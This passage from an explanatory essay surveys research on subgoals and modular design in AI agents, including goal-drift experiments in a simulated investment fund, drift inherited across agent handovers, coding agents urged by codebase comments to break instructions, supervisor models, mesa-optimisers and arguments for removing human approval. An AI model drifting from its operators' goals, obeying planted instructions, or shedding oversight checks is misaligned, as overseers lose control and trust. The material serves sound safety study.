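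The agents did substantially better when they could revise the plan once after a subgoal failed. The revised plans were less like the human plans than the originals, but the agents could complete more of the steps in them. A person who knew the task well but not the website would have found the plans that worked harder to predict than the originals. The researchers also used GPT-5 nano to judge whether each subgoal and task was complete, so the exact rates depend on its judgements, although they checked some of the results by hand.

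### Checking off subgoals

Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that web agents often got stuck partway through a task and repeated the same actions (*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). This behaviour accounted for 42 to 49 per cent of failures in the three models they examined.

Their remedy goes further than having the model declare a plan, but it doesn't enforce the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of subgoals, and at each step the program made it review its past actions and mark which subgoals it had reached. The model could still take any action. Its success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent. The rate fell in only one of the five groups of tasks, from 31.6 to 26.3 per cent, a difference of one task out of nineteen.

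Completing every subgoal was a useful but imperfect sign of success. When another of their agents completed every subgoal, it also completed the task 79 per cent of the time. But it had completed every subgoal in only 60 per cent of its successful runs, because it sometimes found another way to complete the task.

Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. A second network learned to estimate progress P from 0 to 1, and each move from state s to state s′ earned an extra reward of

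α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where α sets the size of the reward. This looks like the shaping that Ng and colleagues proved harmless, with progress as the potential. Here, however, the potential changes as the network learns, and the researchers accept that the strict guarantee no longer holds. They reduce the risk by taking progress labels only from runs that reached the final goal, and by keeping a separate estimate of final success. The trained model solved 43.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.1 per cent for the same model trained with an earlier method, WebRL.

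### Goal drift

An agent can also work competently for a long time while gradually ceasing to pursue its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They measured it in a simulated investment fund run by a language model. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context, instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock suited one goal or the other. The model then received news articles and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal without directly instructing it to change.

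The drift score compares the investments a model makes under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it normally puts 80 per cent of its available money into stocks that suit its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully ("your one and only goal") reduced drift significantly in every case.

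In another of their tests, which is close to Yudkowsky's subgoal stomp, the model had to pursue profit first to build up the fund, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. All the models drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues found evidence that this was partly due to pattern-matching. As the context filled up with purchases made for profit, the model became more likely to continue the pattern. If so, a long record of pursuing a subgoal may be enough to displace the overall goal, even if the model doesn't come to value the subgoal itself.

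### Drift passed from one agent to another

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 simulated quarters, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and asked them to take over. They calculated drift from the holdings at each moment:

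drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

A fund's drift score is 0 if all its money is in the right stocks and 0.25 if 25% is in the wrong ones. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift they had inherited. Models that reasoned before answering resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. When the record included 32 quarters of pursuing a subgoal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

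This is a handover problem like the one between FETCH and CARRY. A model that passes every test from a clean start may fail when it takes over a task from the state another agent left it in. Such handovers are routine when agents delegate work. However, the result for inherited pressure depends on one particular GPT-4o mini record.

Many of the models that failed had recognised the right goal. They put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. An observer who checked only a model's stated goal or its latest purchases would have missed the problem.

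Following the system prompt in a simple test didn't predict resistance to drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily inherited drift. An inherited record had a different effect in a simulated hospital emergency room, so engineers should test the handovers their own systems will make.

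Whether agents keep to an instruction also depends on what it tells them to do. *Technical Report* had already found signs that models drift more from goals that conflict with their values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested this by putting comments in a codebase that urged a coding agent to break one of its instructions. Agents were much more likely to break instructions that opposed strongly held values such as security and privacy. An agent told to leave data unencrypted would thus be easier to persuade to break its instruction than one told to encrypt it. Many people would welcome that difference, but it means that how well an agent keeps to one goal is a poor guide to how well it will keep to another. If an agent always drifts the same way, averaging over repeated runs would not remove the error.

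### Training a supervisor

A second model can monitor an agent for drift during a run. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal drift more broadly, for any case in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the task. In one of its examples, an agent finds the name of the actress it needs in its first search, then searches three more times for the same film instead of moving on.

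Their supervisor works in two stages. At each step it first makes a quick estimate v, between 0 and 1, of how much stepping in now could change the outcome. The probability that it steps in is

odds(v) / (odds(v) + odds(τ))

where τ is a threshold that the operator can change, and odds(v) means v/(1 − v). With τ at 0.8, the odds of the threshold are 4. An estimate of 0.5 has odds of 1 and leads to a 1/5 chance of stepping in, while an estimate of 0.9 has odds of 9 and leads to a 9/13 chance, or about 69 per cent. If the supervisor does step in, it reasons at more length and writes an intervention.

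Training starts from moments in the middle of earlier runs. At each moment, the supervisor tries several interventions, and the system runs the rest of the task with each intervention and without any. The supervisor learns to favour interventions that lead to better results than leaving the agent alone. The quick estimate learns from the size of the change, whether good or bad. It can therefore rank a moment when stepping in usually does harm as high as one when it helps, and the supervisor then depends on its second stage to write a useful intervention.

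Shen and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions that require searching for facts. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The search agent scored 42.70 alone. The same supervising model could also write a plan beforehand or check the answer afterwards, which allows a comparison of the three kinds of help:

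| Help from the supervising model | Change in score, untrained | Change in score, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the run | +1.04 | +3.21 |
| Check after the run | −1.13 | +2.17 |
| Intervene during the run | +1.84 | +6.66 |

The trained supervisor intervened slightly less than once per question. When the operator lowered the threshold so that it intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.11 points. The supervisor also improved three search agents it had not trained with, by 5.92 to 15.78 points.

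These scores measure answer quality, which may improve for reasons other than less drift. The supervisor was a newer and stronger model than the search agent (Qwen3-8B against Qwen2.5-7B), so it may have contributed ideas as well as reducing drift. But the same model helped less when it planned or checked, which suggests the timing of its help mattered. Because the search agent's weights stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that kept learning would adapt to the supervisor, as the reward-maximising warehouse robot did when it took the detour.

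### Teams of agents

Delegation creates more chances for a subgoal to displace the task, because each agent has its own job. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that repeatedly rejects correct answers because its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt. It does its job but keeps the team from finishing, much as a feudal worker carries out an order that doesn't serve the task.

They tested their supervisor on a team of five agents with fixed roles, which scored 42.49 alone and took 9.2 turns per question. The supervisor saw only what one agent handed to the next, and could add a note or send the work back:

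| Frequency of intervention | Change in score, untrained | Change in score, trained | Turns, untrained | Turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of turns | −1.04 | +3.90 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Every handover | −7.14 | +5.34 | 24.1 | 11.9 |

An untrained supervisor made the team perform worse, and more supervision did more harm. Training reversed this on one set of questions that needed several linked facts, where the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9 with the trained supervisor at every handover. On two sets of simpler questions, the score fell by about three points, so even a trained supervisor can hurt performance when the team has little need of one.

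*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of several popular multi-agent systems into fourteen types in three groups: faults in system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. A stronger model may not fix failures in the first two groups, because they depend on how the designer divided the work and what the agents tell one another.

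The structure of the team also affects how far mistakes spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. Its first version reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central coordinator managed them, since a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Central coordination improved performance by 80.9 per cent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts. On tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Dividing the work therefore helps most when the subgoals are nearly independent, which an engineer can check before adding more agents.

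## Is modular design a sound way to make agents safer?

An engineer who divides a task among several agents may hope to make the whole system safer as well as better at the task. Drexler (2019) argues for this in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part. Because one of the services would develop new services, he argues, the collection could do any useful work that a single all-purpose agent could do, without anyone having to build one.

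### Services instead of one agent

Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from use. People learn as they work, but developers can train a system, test it and release a version that no longer changes. A development service then uses data from many copies to produce the next version for testing. Developers can also limit what each component knows and what it remembers between jobs, and have one service criticise another's proposals. Drexler thinks such services could hardly conspire, because a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose. He adds that stronger optimisation for a bounded task tightens control, since it leaves no spare capacity for planning anything else.

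The main objection is that the collection may pursue a goal that none of its parts has. Suppose three services manage the warehouse's stock. One orders each product in proportion to last week's sales. Another stores the best-selling product nearest the packing bench. The third promotes whichever product can leave fastest, which raises its sales by 10 per cent. Products A and B start with equal sales, and apart from the promotion, customers buy each product in proportion to its stock. If A happens to get the place by the bench, its sales grow by 10 per cent a week relative to B's. After twenty weeks, A outsells B by about 6.7 to 1 (1.1²⁰).

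By then the warehouse behaves as if its goal were to sell A. If an employee moved B next to the bench, the storage service would put A back. Each service would pass its own tests. The compositional guarantee wouldn't help, because it covers only the chance of reaching a stated goal. Preventing collusion wouldn't help either, since these services are fixed and never negotiate.

Drexler expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and he concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and an unsafe agent. He argues that such faults are still easier to handle than a single agent that modifies itself, because developers can inspect the parts and learn which combinations cause trouble. That seems right for the warehouse, where an engineer who plotted the sales could find the loop and limit the promotions. The argument is less convincing for a service that coordinates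 many others over several weeks to reach a client's goal, because such a service comes close to being the unified agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

His checks also need services that are different enough to catch one another's mistakes. If a critic and the service it criticises start from the same network, as Hi Robot's planner and controller did, they may make the same errors.

### Guardrails inside a planner

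Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a different kind of modular design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, and a cost module scores that outcome. The agent then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. LeCun's later lecture slides (2023) include learning to represent plans at several levels, so the agent can choose distant subgoals before working out the details. LeCun (2024) wants such systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

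The safety argument is that the designer can write a guardrail into the cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

Suppose the warehouse robot's task penalty is 1 per step, and its guardrail adds 100 for passing within a metre of a person. A shortcut saves five steps but has a 20 per cent chance of bringing the robot that close to someone. The expected guardrail penalty is 20, more than the 5 saved, so the robot takes the longer route. If the designer changes the guardrail, the robot uses the new version from its next plan onwards, without retraining.

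But the agent applies the guardrail to predictions it has learned to make from data. If its world model predicts a 1 per cent chance of meeting someone, the expected guardrail cost falls to 1 and the robot takes the shortcut. Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the robot considers 300 dangerous shortcuts, and the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly predicting an empty aisle for each one. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The robot will choose a shortcut that looks both fast and safe, so it tends to choose plans for which the model's predictions are wrong.

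One part of the cost is fixed, but the agent also learns its own subgoals and a critic that estimates future costs. Each module is differentiable, so engineers can calculate how a small change in its input would change the result and pass corrections back through it. Training the planner's subgoals this way could make them lose their meaning, as Vezhnevets and colleagues warned for FeUdal Networks. But the planner can instead use the corrections only to improve a plan.

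Modular design lets engineers compare the world model's predictions with what happens and find where they are wrong. They can't measure the error in an end-to-end policy's goal as directly. But the comparison doesn't cover conditions the robot hasn't met yet, and a guardrail about people works only if the perception module recognises them.

### Does built-in search reduce learned search?

A planner written by a designer might have another advantage. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggest that a network has less to gain from learning to search if its designers have already built a search in. They are concerned about learned searchers, which they call mesa-optimisers, because training selects such a network for its results, so its goal may differ from the intended one. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network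 is an example of a learned searcher.

They explain the pressure to learn search with a simple model. Training has a total optimisation power P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The agent will face N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can tune the network for every situation, or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. The best x maximises

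(P − f(x))/N + x

Training must divide its tuning among all N situations, but a network that searches can apply its whole search to the one it faces. The advantage of learned search therefore grows as situations become more varied.

Suppose P is 1,000, and for 500 bits training can produce a network that does 10 bits of search, the most that is useful in any situation. A built-in planner supplies 8 of those 10 bits at no cost to training. The optimisation power available in each situation is then:

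| Kinds of situation | No search | Learned search | Built-in planner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 108 | 60 |
| 200 | 5 | 12.5 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 | 9 | 10.5 |

Learned search is worthwhile above 50 kinds of situation without the planner, but only above 250 with it, because it can then add only 2 bits. The planner therefore reduces the pressure to learn search but doesn't remove it. Hubinger and colleagues call their version a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and these numbers only illustrate its logic.

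The argument is weaker when the sub-policies are large networks. FETCH faces few kinds of situation, so it would gain little from search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing AI into narrow services partly for this reason. A controller that follows any written command faces far more kinds. The planner above it chooses the command but doesn't work out how to carry it out, so it may supply little of the information that the controller could use. A larger network can also represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find one that searches. But a small network may be unable to represent the intended goal accurately.

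Hubinger and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not test it experimentally. Researchers could test it by training the same large controller with and without a planner above it, then looking for plans inside each version, as Bush and colleagues did with an agent that plays Sokoban.

Even if the planner prevented learned search, the controller could still have the wrong goal. For example, a robot could head for the north wall out of habit, without searching. Built-in search may help if engineers also train a separate model to predict the task's reward, because training then corrects bad predictions even when they lead to good behaviour. But if the crates always stood by the north wall in training, a model that predicted reward at the wall would be as accurate as one that predicted it at the crates, so training would not correct the error.

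### The bitter lesson

The case against hand-built structure is mostly about performance. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he finds in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes the system. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

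A designer's list of subgoals, such as FETCH, CARRY and RECHARGE, contains the same sort of human knowledge. If the pattern continues, a robot that finds its own way of dividing up the work will eventually outperform one that uses the designer's list.

Sutton's examples are about how well systems perform, however, and a designer might accept a slower robot in exchange for a safer one. A rule that keeps the robot out of an aisle remains useful when delivery methods improve, because it doesn't tell the robot how to deliver crates. The examples aren't evidence for unstructured networks either. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the best chess and Go programs of the time combined hand-written search with learned judgement.

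### Advice or action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen criticizes a different boundary, the one between giving advice and acting on it. A tool AI only gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. Gwern argues that agents that act for themselves will replace such tools, partly because people want results more than advice and partly because waiting for a person takes time.

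Suppose the warehouse robot takes 10 seconds to choose a route and a supervisor takes another 10 to approve it. Removing the approval would make each decision twice as fast. If a better policy needs only 1 second, removing the approval cuts each decision from 11 seconds to 1, making it eleven times as fast. The incentive to remove the supervisor therefore grows as the robot improves. The supervisor may also become less useful. Gwern writes that in chess played by teams of people and computers, more and more victories from around 2007 came from exploiting the humans' mistakes.

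Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to gather and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. As with single actions and options, this argument covers only the best achievable performance, not how well training will work or how predictable the result will be.

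A modular robot is already an agent, so Gwern's argument counts against approval steps more than against modules. Drexler answers that oversight needn't delay every step. He argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its main loop, because basic research doesn't act directly on the world. Warehouse robots do, but the supervisor could approve only actions that can't be undone. If those make up one decision in twenty, approval adds an average of half a second per decision, and the improved robot takes 1.5 seconds instead of 11. The system then needs a reliable way to decide which actions can't be undone.

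### Options that the agent discovers

Sutton helped to invent options before he wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and he has since put them at the centre of his own design for an intelligent agent. He calls it OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps that the agent repeats:

1. It constructs a new feature of its state, such as a number that is high when the robot is beside a loading ramp.
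2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option.
5. It plans with the model.

OaK shows why hierarchy and learning are compatible. *The Bitter Lesson* objects to building in what people have discovered, but recommends building in methods of discovery. FETCH is something the designer has already discovered, whereas options, models and planning are general methods that let the agent make its own discoveries. The subtasks can also be reward-respecting, which means the agent still takes the main task's reward into account while pursuing them.

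But OaK removes much of what made a hierarchy attractive to an engineer who wants to predict the robot's behavior. The designer still supplies the reward and the learning algorithm but no longer chooses the subgoals, names them or decides when an option should stop. Every component also keeps learning, whereas Drexler's releases are fixed and tested. An option may behave differently a month after passing its tests, and the robot may have added new options by then.

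The engineer could still check more than she could with an ordinary end-to-end policy, because each option comes with a model that predicts its result, and she could compare that prediction with what the robot does. But she would need to understand the features the model uses to express its prediction, and nothing leads the robot to choose features that people can read.

For now, OaK is mostly a plan. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he had no large-scale examples to show, mainly because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Neural networks that keep learning can forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn on their own, according to The Decoder's *Turing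 Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

### Will developers keep the boundaries?

Drexler doesn't expect safety to require much sacrifice, because he thinks developers will find it practical to build from separate, tested services anyway. Gwern expects constant pressure towards more autonomy, although regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, also argues that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense.

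The founders of Oak Lab want people to do less of the work of teaching an agent. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Javed points out that engineers have to find and fix the faults in the simulators that train self-driving cars, and asks why the agent can't do this itself. He is talking about simulators and training data, not safety checks, but an engineer who corrects a simulator has a chance to notice what the agent is learning from it. Sutton says in the same interview that built-in knowledge and learning needn't conflict in principle, but people have treated them as enemies in practice. LeCun, by contrast, lists control and safety among the basic requirements of his design. None of the three gives a measurement of what an agent would lose by having a safety boundary.

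How a boundary between modules affects performance probably depends on the boundary. Enforced plans improved performance on simulated household chores, and hand-written steering options improved it in De Cooman and Suykens's training runs, so developers have good reason to keep boundaries like these. But a developer who keeps only the boundaries that improve performance would drop commitment to subgoals and human approval wherever they reduce it, even though commitment can make a robot easier to predict and approval gives a person the chance to stop a mistake.

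Removing boundaries one at a time can also look safer than it is. Suppose a robot has three independent checks, each of which catches 90 per cent of dangerous proposals, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If developers remove the slowest check, one in 100 gets through. But a test of the two remaining checks on 100 dangerous proposals has a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures. The developers may conclude that the third check was unnecessary and remove another for the same reason, which would let one in ten through. Testing on 1,000 dangerous proposals would make the difference much harder to miss, because they could expect about one failure with three checks and ten with two.
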